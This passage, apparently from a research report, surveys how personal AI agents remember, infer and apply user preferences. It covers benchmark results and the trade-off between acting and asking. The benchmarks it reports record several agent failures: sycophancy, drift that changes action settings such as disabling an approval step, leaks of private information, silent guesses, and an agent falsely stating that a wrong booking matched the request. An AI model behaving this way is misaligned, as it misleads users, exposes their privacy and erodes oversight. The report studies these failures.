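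Li and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four kinds of memory, with no memory, and with the correct setting written into the prompt. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models. The second column covers preferences that differ between work and personal life, where the agent had to choose correctly in both. The third covers preferences that the user changed, where the agent had to choose correctly both before and after the change.

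| Memory | Correct choice | Correct in both contexts | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Search of raw messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| Text file, read in full | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Correct setting in the prompt | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Random choice would score 45.2% in the first column. After four months of feedback, the three systems that search a store did no better than an agent that had never interacted with the user. Li and colleagues examined what these systems had put into the context window just before the agent chose, and found a usable preference in only 7 of 334 cases. When the agent used the text file, they found one in 60 of 111 cases.

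In the two cases traced through the stores, all three systems (raw-message search, Mem0 and MemOS) had recorded the user's preference but failed to retrieve it. One user had objected to an unrequested reminder. When a similar situation arose, raw-message search returned the old reminder without the objection, Mem0 and MemOS returned other past events, and the agent again chose to be highly proactive. Cosine similarity makes this kind of failure likely because a request about a work project resembles other messages about work projects more than it resembles "please stop doing that".

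The text file avoided this problem because the agent read all of it every time. But it caused another problem, and scored lower than no memory in the second column. For example, one user asked the agent in a personal session to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this under a general heading, without the condition that it applied only to personal life, and recorded a later correction from work as a narrow exception. When the user wanted several work topics organised together, three of the four models still handled them one at a time.

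Four users based on sitcom characters are a narrow sample, and the text file's average gain of 9.6 points has a margin of about six points either way. Reading a whole file also becomes less practical as the file grows. Searchable memory may still be useful, since Li and colleagues point to another benchmark in which agents with Mem0, MemOS or a search of past dialogue answered most questions about what a user likes. Searching by similarity works for such questions because a question about favourite restaurants resembles a note about restaurants.

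### Memories applied where they do not belong

A harness can also retrieve a note that is true, current and similar to the task but should not influence it. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a note is among the top k results and whether it is admissible, meaning appropriate for the task. Ordinary retrieval checks only the first. For instance, a note about the user's illness may share enough words with an email to a colleague that the harness retrieves it and the model mentions the illness.

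They tested three memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS) and OpenClaw with six models, looking for three kinds of failure when the user is honest and the notes are true. The first, tested in 200 cases, was leakage of a memory from one part of life into another. The second, also tested in 200 cases, was sycophancy, in which the model agrees with the user's beliefs when it should give an objective answer. The third, tested in 105 cases, was what they call tool-call drift, in which a personal trait changes the settings of a consequential action. For example, an agent whose notes describe an impatient user might switch off the approval step in a work process. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, graded all the answers.

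The models gave sycophantic answers in 19% of cases on average without memory and in 38% to 45% with it, depending on the system. Tool-call drift rose from 39% to between 61% and 76%. The 39% baseline means that models often chose bad settings even with no notes about the user.

The models differed widely in how often they leaked memories into unrelated tasks. GPT-5.1 did so in no more than 2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% to 26%, and the small Qwen-3-8B in more than 70%. Memory increased tool-call drift even in GPT-5.1, from 29% to as much as 49%, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6 drift rose from 23% to between 77% and 91%. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may be better at ignoring irrelevant memories.

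To address this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues built MemGate, a small neural network that sits between the memory store and the model. For each pair of a request and a note, it produces numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the note's embedding by them to weaken the parts of its meaning that don't suit the request. It then recomputes the cosine similarity between the note and the request. They trained MemGate on 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a request with one appropriate and one inappropriate note.

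With OpenClaw and GPT-4o-mini, MemGate reduced leakage from 27% to 3.5% and added about a tenth of a second to each search. The agent also scored slightly higher on a separate test of ordinary recall, so the filter wasn't simply blocking memory. Sycophancy barely changed, from 33.5% to 31.5%. Tool-call drift returned nearly to its level without memory with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell only from 63% to 54% with GPT-4o-mini and OpenClaw. For the dinner errand, a filter like this could keep a note about the user's blood pressure out of the invitation, but it might also hold back Sam's nut allergy if it treated health as a separate subject from dinner.

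### Comparing the remedies

With a longer context window, the harness would not have to be as selective about what the model reads. If the model could read the whole history, it would not depend on a search that might miss the message in which Sam cancelled. MemArena doesn't test this directly, because its models could not read 360,000 tokens at once, so plain context left out much of the history. It does show that reading more context delays the answer. On a desktop machine, the 32B model took 6.2 seconds to begin an answer from plain context and 2.6 seconds with keyword search.

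According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a summary of an interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks it is implausible that context windows will grow from 2 million to a billion tokens without a breakthrough, because the computation grows with the square of the length. A window 500 times as long would need 250,000 times as many comparisons between tokens. But Zhang and Ma estimate that one person's conversations amount to under 4 million tokens a year, so a personal agent could do a lot with much less than a billion. The harder problem is that a longer window would also include every outdated note, and *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* found that a model can choose the old fact even when the new one is also in its context.

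Improving retrieval is easier. Dating notes and making searches skip withdrawn entries require no new kind of model, and in Murshed's test these changes repaired most of the damage from outdated facts. They help less when the needed note doesn't resemble the request, as in MemPABench. A harness could instead load preferences about the agent's behaviour every time and search only for facts, which would combine the strengths of the text file and the searchable store. It would still have to record when a preference applies only in certain settings, such as at work.

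Memory files that users can edit give them the final say over what an agent remembers. Reece (2026), a software developer, considers the text files of OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent Codex fairly transparent for this reason. ChatGPT's background memory process is harder to inspect. According to OpenAI, the summary that users can correct may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, and choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the chat or file that a detail came from.

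Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a meeting at Stanford, proposes a more systematic version. Each entry would carry its source, date and degree of confidence, and the store would keep what the user declared separate from what a model inferred. "Sam is vegetarian (user, March 2025)" is much easier to question than "Sam is vegetarian" alone. The report does not include a trial of this design. It also warns that earlier systems failed to spread partly because they relied on users to keep supplying data. Having to check the agent's memory often may put users off too.

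The remaining option is to train the model itself on one user's history and feedback. The user's habits would then shape its behavior without any need to retrieve notes. But the maker would have to train and run a separate variant for each user, and deleting a fact from a trained network is much harder than deleting a line from a file. Whether notes can ever replace such training is disputed.

### Notes or learning on the job

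Patel made the case for training in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). He argued that the greatest weakness of language models is their lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after the initial training. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model starts every session with the same abilities, whatever its user told it the day before.

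Dwarkesh Patel's essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) compares correcting a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, the teacher sends her away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play from the notes. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel had spent more than 100 hours building language-model tools for his podcast. He found that a model could pick up his style within a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve this. The coding agent Claude Code would undo an improvement it had worked out with him because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

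Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay of December 2025, he expected progress to start gradually, with companies releasing products in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and then taking another five to ten years to reach the human level. He also saw evidence of this gap in how AI companies spend their money. In an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that companies train models in advance to use web browsers and Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day need. In November 2026, he shortened his forecasts for AI.

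Several people disagreed with the first essay. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that training by trial and error can resemble human learning if the model updates itself after noticing that something went well or badly. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples for each lesson, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought that most useful tasks fail for other reasons, such as the model being confused or being a poor agent. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, expected even odds by the end of 2028. In that scenario, companies retrain their models on new experience from real work, first weekly and then daily, before they find a more elegant method. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less sceptical than Patel about the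 pace of progress.

MemPABench, published more than a year later, comes close to testing Patel's claim and supports part of it. After 94 sessions of feedback, the best memory system raised the share of correct choices from 50% to 59%, which a new human assistant would surely exceed. But when Li and colleagues wrote the right setting and its definition into the prompt, the agents chose correctly 99% of the time. A sentence or two was therefore enough to convey these preferences, but the agents lacked a way to infer that text from a user's reactions and recall it when needed.

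Choosing the right setting was still easier than acting on it. For five of the settings, including brief answers and hidden reasoning, the agents acted on their correct choice in only 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the others. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Li and colleagues attribute such lapses to habits the models learned in training. Patel's saxophone comparison fits better here, because the agent had the right instruction but did not carry it out.

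For most of the dinner errand, notes seem better than training. Sam's diet, for example, is a fact that may change, and the user should be able to see and correct it. Training seems more useful for style, such as message length or how the user writes to old friends. Even ideal retrieval would not prevent every mistake, since the best model in MemArena got 30% of the reasoning questions wrong when given the correct conversations. In many cases, no conversation contains the answer. Nobody told the agent how much the user likes to spend on dinner, for example, so it can only infer this from past bookings.

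## Inferring preferences from a person's records

An agent can retrieve a record that a user sat by the window on a flight to Lisbon, but it has to infer which seat the user wants on the next flight, and that inference can be wrong even if every stored record is correct.

### Twelve flights and three predictions

Suppose a user's airline account lists twelve past flights. The user sat by the window on the first eight and on the aisle on the last four. Seven of the window flights took under three hours. The eighth window flight and all four aisle flights took longer. The user now asks the agent to book a flight and doesn't mention a seat.

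The simplest method is a frequency count. If a user chose a window seat on 8 of 12 flights, the agent predicts a 67% probability of a window seat for every trip.

A recency-weighted estimate gives newer flights more influence. If each of the last four flights counts as 1, each of the four before them as 1/2 and each of the first four as 1/4, the aisle gets 4 points and the window gets 2 + 1 = 3. The agent now predicts the aisle, with a probability of 4/7 or 57%. But the records don't determine the weights. With weights of 1, 3/4 and 9/16, the window gets 5.25 points and the agent predicts the window instead.

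The agent can also count short and long flights separately, which makes the prediction depend on the trip.

| Method | Two-hour flight | Nine-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency count | Window, 67% | Window, 67% |
| Recency-weighted estimate | Aisle, 57% | Aisle, 57% |
| Rule conditioned on trip length | Window, 100% (7 of 7) | Aisle, 80% (4 of 5) |

The last rule fits the records best, but it relies on only five long flights, and other explanations fit almost as well. For example, the user may have hurt a knee in the spring, in which case they would want an aisle seat on short flights too. The seat is not clearly what Ning and colleagues call an inferable detail, because the dominant pattern and the recent one disagree.

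Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh such explanations. The agent starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates it after every choice:

P(preferences | all choices) ∝ P(latest choice | preferences) × P(preferences | earlier choices)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An explanation gains probability if it made the latest choice likely.

Language models don't infer preferences well without training for it, as Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. In their test, a simulated user chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user had a hidden weight for each. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly served as the standard. Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters,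 agreed with the program's recommendations about a third of the time, as often as random guessing would.

Training the model on users' actual choices raised its agreement with the program to 69%, and training it on the program's recommendations raised it to 84%. The comparison favors the second method because the program's recommendations were also the standard for measuring agreement. Still, the program's best guesses may teach the model more than users' actual choices do. After one or two rounds, a user's next choice can depend on preference weights that can't yet be inferred from the evidence, whereas the program's guess always follows from what the model has seen.

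### Three forms of user model

An agent can draw its conclusions in advance and store them as a written profile. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches a person's screen or email and writes statements about them. Each statement links to its evidence and has scores for confidence and for how quickly it will go out of date. From a wedding invitation, for example, the system might infer that the user is invited (confidence 1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4). Eighteen people judged the statements the system wrote from their own email, and rated 76% accurate overall, including all of those with the highest confidence.

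A profile is a summary, so it can omit the conditions on a preference. If it contains only "prefers window seats", the agent can no longer find out that the user switches to the aisle on long flights.

The second form is the raw history, which the agent reads when a request arrives. Google's Personal Intelligence works largely this way. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that a user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's million-token context window by orders of magnitude, so the model searches for the relevant pieces. To suggest restaurants near a hotel, it looks up the hotel booking and past restaurant reservations. Using the raw history keeps the details, but the agent has to infer the user's preferences again for each request, and it can miss the records that matter.

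The third form is learned parameters, which come from training a model on one person's history and leave the user no text to read or correct. Tsvilodub and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with models that had learned to infer any user's preferences rather than store one user's. They had to train separate programs to decode a model's internal activity and find out what it had inferred about a user.

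### PersonaMem-v3: profiles against raw history

Jiang and colleagues compared the first two forms in PersonaMem-v3. Their 200 test users come from more than a million real social-media events. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each test user's events from a pool of about ten people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 suggested up to three preferences that might explain each event, and Jiang's team kept those with enough repeated support. A lasting preference based on explicit actions, such as likes, needed 20 points, at one point per action. The team then spread each user's history across six simulated apps, including three social networks, a chatbot and a calendar.

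The tasks include answering questions, ranking posts, replying to friends and leaving out personal details that don't belong. Claude Opus 4.8, searching the history with the coding agent Claude Code, scored 53.7%, the highest of eight combinations of model and method. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores with four kinds of access to the same histories.

| Access to the history | Overall score | Tokens per request | Personalised answers | Changed preferences | Finding a half-remembered item |
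|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 53.4% | 417,200 | 46.6% | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| Written profile | 49.4% | 5,300 | 57.7% | 79.7% | 6.2% |
| Retrieved facts (Mem0) | 48.8% | 3,600 | 53.7% | 56.9% | 25.7% |
| Searching files (Codex) | 53.2% | 131,600 | 52.0% | 67.9% | 55.6% |

The profile gave the best personalised answers while using about an eightieth of the tokens that the whole history did. It was almost useless for finding an old post from a vague description, because it didn't contain the post. Doubling the profile's maximum length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens raised the share of facts that remained after later rewriting from 83% to 91%, but task scores changed only modestly.

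Every method had trouble with expired preferences. With Mem0, GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated preference in 51% of the relevant answers, for example by returning to a cruise the user was no longer planning, compared with 26% with the written profile. Such changes are easy to miss because most preferences last. Among 1,554 sustained interests that Jiang and colleagues traced over the 30 days, 77% kept getting new support, 13% faded and 8% were emerging. An agent that treats the four aisle flights as a passing exception is assuming that the earlier preference still holds, which is usually correct.

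Whether a user's whole history or a profile works better also depends on the model that reads it. On three tests of withholding personal information, GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% with the whole history and 71.0% with a profile, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0% with the history and 69.9% with the profile. When the user had recently been through something like a divorce or an illness, Gemini leaked private information in 37% of its answers with the whole history and 6.5% with the profile.

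### MyPCBench: one person's whole computer

PersonaMem-v3 gives the agent a history that the researchers collected. On a real computer, the agent has to find the evidence among bank statements, messages and old orders, then act on it. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), released in June, recreates such a computer as a Linux desktop with 17 simulated web applications, all already signed in and modelled on services such as Gmail, Uber and OpenTable.

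The computer belongs to Michael Scott, the paper-company manager from the American version of *The Office*. It holds 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events, 402 food-delivery orders and 32 restaurant reservations. The records are consistent with each other, so a trip to Philadelphia appears as a flight, a place to stay, card payments, a calendar entry and messages to friends.

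Jang and colleagues adapted the 184 tasks from requests in OpenClaw's online community. Sixty-four are single actions, such as sending Pam $100, and 48 combine steps in several applications. Another 25 check a claim against the records, such as whether Michael can afford two holidays, and 23 require totals or reports. Thirteen look up a single fact, and 11 are "pattern inference" tasks, such as working out how much Michael usually tips on food deliveries.

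Each model could take up to 100 turns, using the screen and a command line. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checked 3 to 13 criteria per task. In the table, "fully solved" means the attempt met every criterion, and the other columns show partial credit.

| Model | Fully solved | Criteria met, all tasks | Criteria met, lookup | Criteria met, pattern inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% | 83.8% | 94.7% |
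| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% | 66.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% | 58.5% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 7.6% | 42.5% | 33.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% | 19.2% | 6.1% |

Jang and colleagues list pattern inference among the hardest categories, but Opus 4.6 did best on it, fully solving 82% of those tasks compared with 54% of the lookups. The category has 11 tasks, each run once, so a single task changes the result by nine points. The tasks are also closer to a frequency count than to the seat problem. For example, Michael's usual tip is a fact about his past behaviour, and the researchers made sure the records contained the answer.

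Tasks that used more applications were harder. Opus 4.6 fully solved 66% of the tasks that used one application and 36% of the 22 tasks that used seven or more. GPT-5.5 solved only one of those 22.

The judge mostly attributed failed criteria to unfinished work. The agents stopped too early in 354 cases and never opened a necessary application in 323. They gave up after an error or an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA in 129, left a file unfinished or unsaved in 47, and invented a personal detail in 31. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini accounted for 235 of the early stops. The Claude models often read data through scripts without opening the application on screen, so they failed some criteria even though a user might not have minded. None of the five categories covers wrong conclusions drawn from genuine records, so the counts don't measure how often the agents misjudged what Michael wanted.

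### VitaBench 2.0: supplying the right preferences

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the agent doesn't have to infer the preferences. It used 56 invented users with 2,286 preferences, and 819 tasks involving deliveries, local services and travel. Between tasks, the agent received new conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews, mixed with irrelevant activity. Preferences could appear, change or disappear. For example, a teacher in Sichuan liked fruit tea with half the sugar and no ice, then decided that only watermelon still tasted refreshing.

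She also told the agent to prefer watermelon from then on, so some tasks test memory more than inference. But when the agent asked about a preference during a task, the simulated users gave answers such as "whatever" or "you decide", which forced it to rely on the history.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best. With the full history, it succeeded in 50.3% of attempts and completed 33.7% of the tasks in all four attempts. Its success rate fell to 45.4% when it kept its own written memory and to 43.0% when it searched stored records by similarity.

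Chen and colleagues then gave the models the correct preferences for each task. DeepSeek's models reached 52.7% and Claude's 51.2%, while most other families stayed below 50%, so about half of the tasks remained unsolved. Some of these probably required asking the user a question, because a preference can depend on information the agent doesn't have, such as whether a meeting is in the morning. But agents also failed to use the preferences they were given. In an analysis of DeepSeek's failures, most errors concerned preferences, and agents often chose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user.

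All three tests used models older than the best ones of late 2026, which may more reliably use a preference they are given. Even with better models, some of what a person wants will still be missing from the records.

### What records leave out

A booking confirmation lists the seat the user got, but not the seats that were available. Suppose the agent assumes that people who prefer the aisle choose it 90% of the time, and people who prefer the window choose the aisle 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each aisle booking multiplies the odds that the user prefers the aisle by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and four bookings multiply them by 9⁴ = 6,561. If the window seats had sold out each time, people with either preference would have taken the aisle, so the odds should not have changed.

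Constraints like this distort inferred preferences more than random noise does, because they push every choice in the same direction. If an employer pays only for the cheapest fare and the cheapest flights leave early, a traveller can appear to prefer early departures, and each new booking strengthens that mistaken inference. By contrast, when Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one of the five flight choices with a random one, the trained models did about as well as before, though three random choices lowered their scores.

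People also buy things for others. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday and then gets suggestions for more concerts. Shared household accounts cause the same confusion. An agent may also recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes someone who doesn't love golf but has hundreds of photos from a golf course because they love their son, who plays.

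Goals that the user has not yet acted on are even harder to infer. Someone who has just decided to eat less meat has years of steakhouse receipts and perhaps no record of the decision. Global Memory Workshop argues that current systems model recent behaviour well but miss constraints and long-term aims, such as learning a skill or managing an illness. Some goals leave traces before the user acts, as with the wedding suit. But the system gave its guess about the suit a confidence of only 0.4, which seems too low to justify placing an order.

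Products built to hold people's attention distort the evidence further. The workshop's report argues that when a company optimises for engagement, its systems learn what reliably gets a reaction, which may not be what helps the person. PersonaMem-v3 has part of this problem. In its main ranking task, the correct post is the one the user engaged with soon afterwards, so a model scores well for predicting a late-night click even if the user regrets it. Skips are also hard to interpret. They make up almost 64% of the events, and people skip posts because they are busy as well as because they dislike them. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues never inferred a dislike from a single skip.

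An agent can also distort the records it learns from. If it wrongly guesses that a user prefers aisle seats and books one, and the user doesn't bother to change it, the account will show another aisle booking. Recording the agent's choices separately from the user's would keep the agent from treating its own guess as confirmation of the user's preference.

The easiest way to fix a wrong inference is often for the user to correct it. Woodward gives the example "Remember, I prefer window seats", which establishes the preference more firmly than twelve bookings can. A correction helps only if the agent applies it, and Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may suggest a steakhouse again a week after a user has said they don't usually eat steak.

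### Tests built on invented people

MyPCBench and iPrefBench each use one invented person. Jang and colleagues chose depth over variety, and note that their results may not apply to people from other backgrounds or countries. An agent that correctly infers the preferences of a salaried American manager may misjudge those of someone who shares a bank account with relatives or pays mostly in cash.

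Michael Scott is also a famous character from *The Office*, which Jang and colleagues used to help fill his computer. A model that learned about the series in training could therefore guess some of his habits without finding the evidence. MemPABench disguises its sitcom characters for this reason.

Adding more invented people solves only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues wrote each user's preferences first and then generated records to reflect them, so the evidence is more orderly than a real person's records. PersonaMem-v3 starts from real behaviour, but GPT-5.5 inferred the preferences behind it and was also one of the models tested. Each test user combines events from several people, so nobody can confirm what that user wanted. In their email study, Shaikh and colleagues asked 18 participants whether statements about them were accurate, but not whether an agent would act correctly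 on their preferences, for example by booking the right seat.

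## Choosing between acting and asking

Even with complete records, an agent can't infer every detail it needs for many requests. If a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant but has to ask for the time and party size. It saves the user little effort if it also asks which restaurant, and it will often book the wrong table if it guesses the time and party size.

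When a request is underspecified, the agent has to notice which details are missing and work out which of them it can settle from the records. It then has to decide whether the remaining details matter enough to justify interrupting the user.

### When a question is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program Horvitz built at Microsoft Research that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. The paper's rule for deciding among these options is to choose the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

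If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utility (EU) of acting is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Here u is the value of each outcome. Asking and doing nothing have equations of the same form. Suppose a wanted appointment is worth 5, an unwanted one is worth -100, asking subtracts 1 whatever the answer, and doing nothing is worth 0. Then LookOut should do nothing if p is below 20%, ask if p is between 20% and 99%, and act if p is above 99%. The lower threshold matters mainly for help the user did not request.

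With the restaurant, the user has already requested a booking, and only the details are uncertain. Let p now be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, and assume that a question always produces the right answer. With the same values, the two options are worth:

EU(act) = 5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100

EU(ask) = 5 − 1 = 4

Acting at once is better only if 105p − 100 is greater than 4, so p has to be above 104/105, or about 99%. If a wrong booking costs only 5, perhaps because the user can cancel it for free, EU(act) becomes 10p − 5 and the threshold falls to 90%. In general, an agent should act without asking if

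p > 1 − q / (v + c)

where q is the cost of a question, v is the value of a right action and c is the cost of a wrong one.

Small doubts add up under this rule. If an agent is 97% sure of each of the restaurant, the time and the party size, and these are independent, it has only a 91% chance of getting all three right. That is enough for the booking with free cancellation but not for the expensive one.

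Horvitz points out that interruptions are more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. If this raises the penalty for asking from 1 to 3, the two thresholds fall to 97% and 70%. LookOut measured how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar, and timed its offers to match. It also let users set the thresholds themselves. Some people may not want any questions, and the personal-memory test by Li and colleagues includes a setting in which the agent should pick a sensible default and carry on.

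An agent that asks a question can reduce the delay by working while it waits for the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who supervises several agents and answers only occasionally. Each agent continues with the steps that don't depend on the answer, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer in existing records first. For the restaurant booking, the agent could ask about the time and party size, then check which tables are free while it waits.

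An agent can also do part of the task. When LookOut could not determine which day an email referred to, it opened a view of the likely week and let the user choose the day. A restaurant agent could similarly open the right booking page and leave the time blank.

All of this assumes the agent detects that it has a decision to make. If it doesn't detect that the party size is missing, it has no p to compare with a threshold.

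### How often agents ask in iPrefBench

Ning and colleagues, from Ohio State University and Apple, designed iPrefBench in October 2026 to test how agents choose between acting and asking. They put the phone owner's whole history into the agent's context, so that a failed search could not explain a wrong inference. Of the 130 tasks, 58.5% include at least one detail that the agent can learn only by asking. Where possible, the researchers chose values for these details that differed from the app's defaults, so that agents were less likely to succeed by luck.

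The agents' questions were scored on recall and precision. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its requests for information that covered a new ask-only detail. Suppose a task has two ask-only details, and an agent asks for the restaurant, then the time, then the time again. If only one of those three requests covers a new ask-only detail, the agent's recall is 50% and its precision is 33%. An agent that asks about everything gets high recall but low precision, while one that asks a single good question and guesses the rest gets high precision but low recall.

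| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
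| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Even Claude Opus 5 asked about fewer than half of the details that only the user could supply. It sent about one message for every three tasks, and roughly a third of its requests were unnecessary or repeated. A judge model rated almost all of the questions specific and easy to answer, so their wording was rarely the problem.

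Kimi K3 got 39.3% of the ask-only details right, but its recall was only 15.9%. The two figures are averaged over tasks differently, but a gap this wide suggests that many of its guesses were lucky, despite the researchers' precautions. In real use, lucky guesses would hide the problem until the model guessed wrong.

### Silent defaults, silent guesses and wrong inferences

Ning and colleagues read every failed attempt by Claude Sonnet 5 (79 tasks) and Qwen 3.8-27B (96 tasks). They sorted the errors by where the missing detail should have come from and whether the agent had recognised that the detail needed deciding.

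| Source of the detail | The agent never considered it | The agent considered it and got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Silent default | Silent guess |
| The user's history | Missed inference | Wrong inference |

At least one of these errors appeared in 89% of Sonnet 5's failures and 84% of Qwen's.

In a silent default, the agent keeps a value that the app has already filled in. Asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", one agent kept the preset departure and return dates without ever treating them as a choice in its reasoning. In a silent guess, the agent notices that a detail is missing and fills it in without asking. When a user wanted a ride with friends, the agent assumed a group of at most four and ordered a car that was one seat too small. Qwen's reasoning often included the question of whether to ask, followed by an argument for guessing.

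The other two errors, wrong inferences and missed inferences, concern the user's history. An agent asked to record the user's "usual morning workout" started a run because the history contained many morning runs. This inference was wrong because the user had switched to cycling over the past month. A missed inference was one of several errors in a dinner booking. The user wanted a table at a good Japanese restaurant the next evening. The agent booked an izakaya, a kind of Japanese pub, for two people at 7:00, using the app's default party size and the first free time. The user had wanted a table for three at 7:30. The agent also left the seating preference blank, although this user normally chose the bar at such places. Before confirming, it wrote that everything matched the request.

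Horvitz's rule could prevent a silent guess if the agent estimated its confidence accurately, but it can't prevent a silent default because the agent never compares acting with asking. A booking app could help prevent silent defaults by leaving the party size empty until someone chooses it, although people who book by hand would need an extra tap.

The agents asked more questions when they met a visible obstacle. In the 13 tasks where the user's preferred option was unavailable, they asked questions 2.3 times as often as in the full set, but they did not always ask. One user wanted the ribeye steak from a previous Costco order and would have accepted a strip steak from another shop. The ribeye was no longer available, and the agent tried ten different searches for it instead of asking about a substitute.

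### More questions, or more history

Ning and colleagues then tested two possible remedies. The first was a clarification phase before the task, in which the agent had to read the request and the history, identify what it could not determine from the history, and ask about it.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 with clarification phase | Qwen 3.8-27B | Qwen with clarification phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
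| Tasks fully completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Sonnet 5 completed 14.6 percentage points more tasks but sent about 1.1 extra messages per task. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the values used in Horvitz's rule. If a right result scores 5, a wrong one scores −5 and each message subtracts 1, the extra successes add about 1.5 points per task, slightly more than the messages subtract. If a wrong result scores −100, the extra successes add about 15. A compulsory phase therefore makes sense before an expensive purchase, but for everyday errands the benefit could disappear if the user finds questions even slightly more annoying than assumed here.

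The clarification phase also gives a rough idea of how much agents could improve just by asking better questions. Sonnet 5 asked about 85% of the details it could learn only from the user, and still failed 46% of the tasks. Its scores for actions and for details it could have inferred hardly changed, so most of the remaining failures probably came from those two areas.

The second experiment varied how much of the history the agent received. Qwen got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the request. Giving it the full history did not raise the score. The agents also asked fewer questions as the history grew, and a larger share of those questions were necessary.

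But more history did not help the agents identify what they still needed to ask. Their scores on ask-only details barely changed, and Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with all of it. A likely reason is that a long history contains a plausible answer to almost any question. If the user usually books for two, the agent can assume two for tomorrow as well, although past bookings cannot show who is coming this time. Better memory may therefore even make agents more likely to guess instead of asking.

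### AppWorld-UL and the cost of having to ask

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of reasons for contacting the user. Its 516 tasks were adapted from complete tasks in an existing benchmark, which uses imitations of nine apps, including Amazon and Spotify. The tasks were changed so that the agent needed information from a simulated user.

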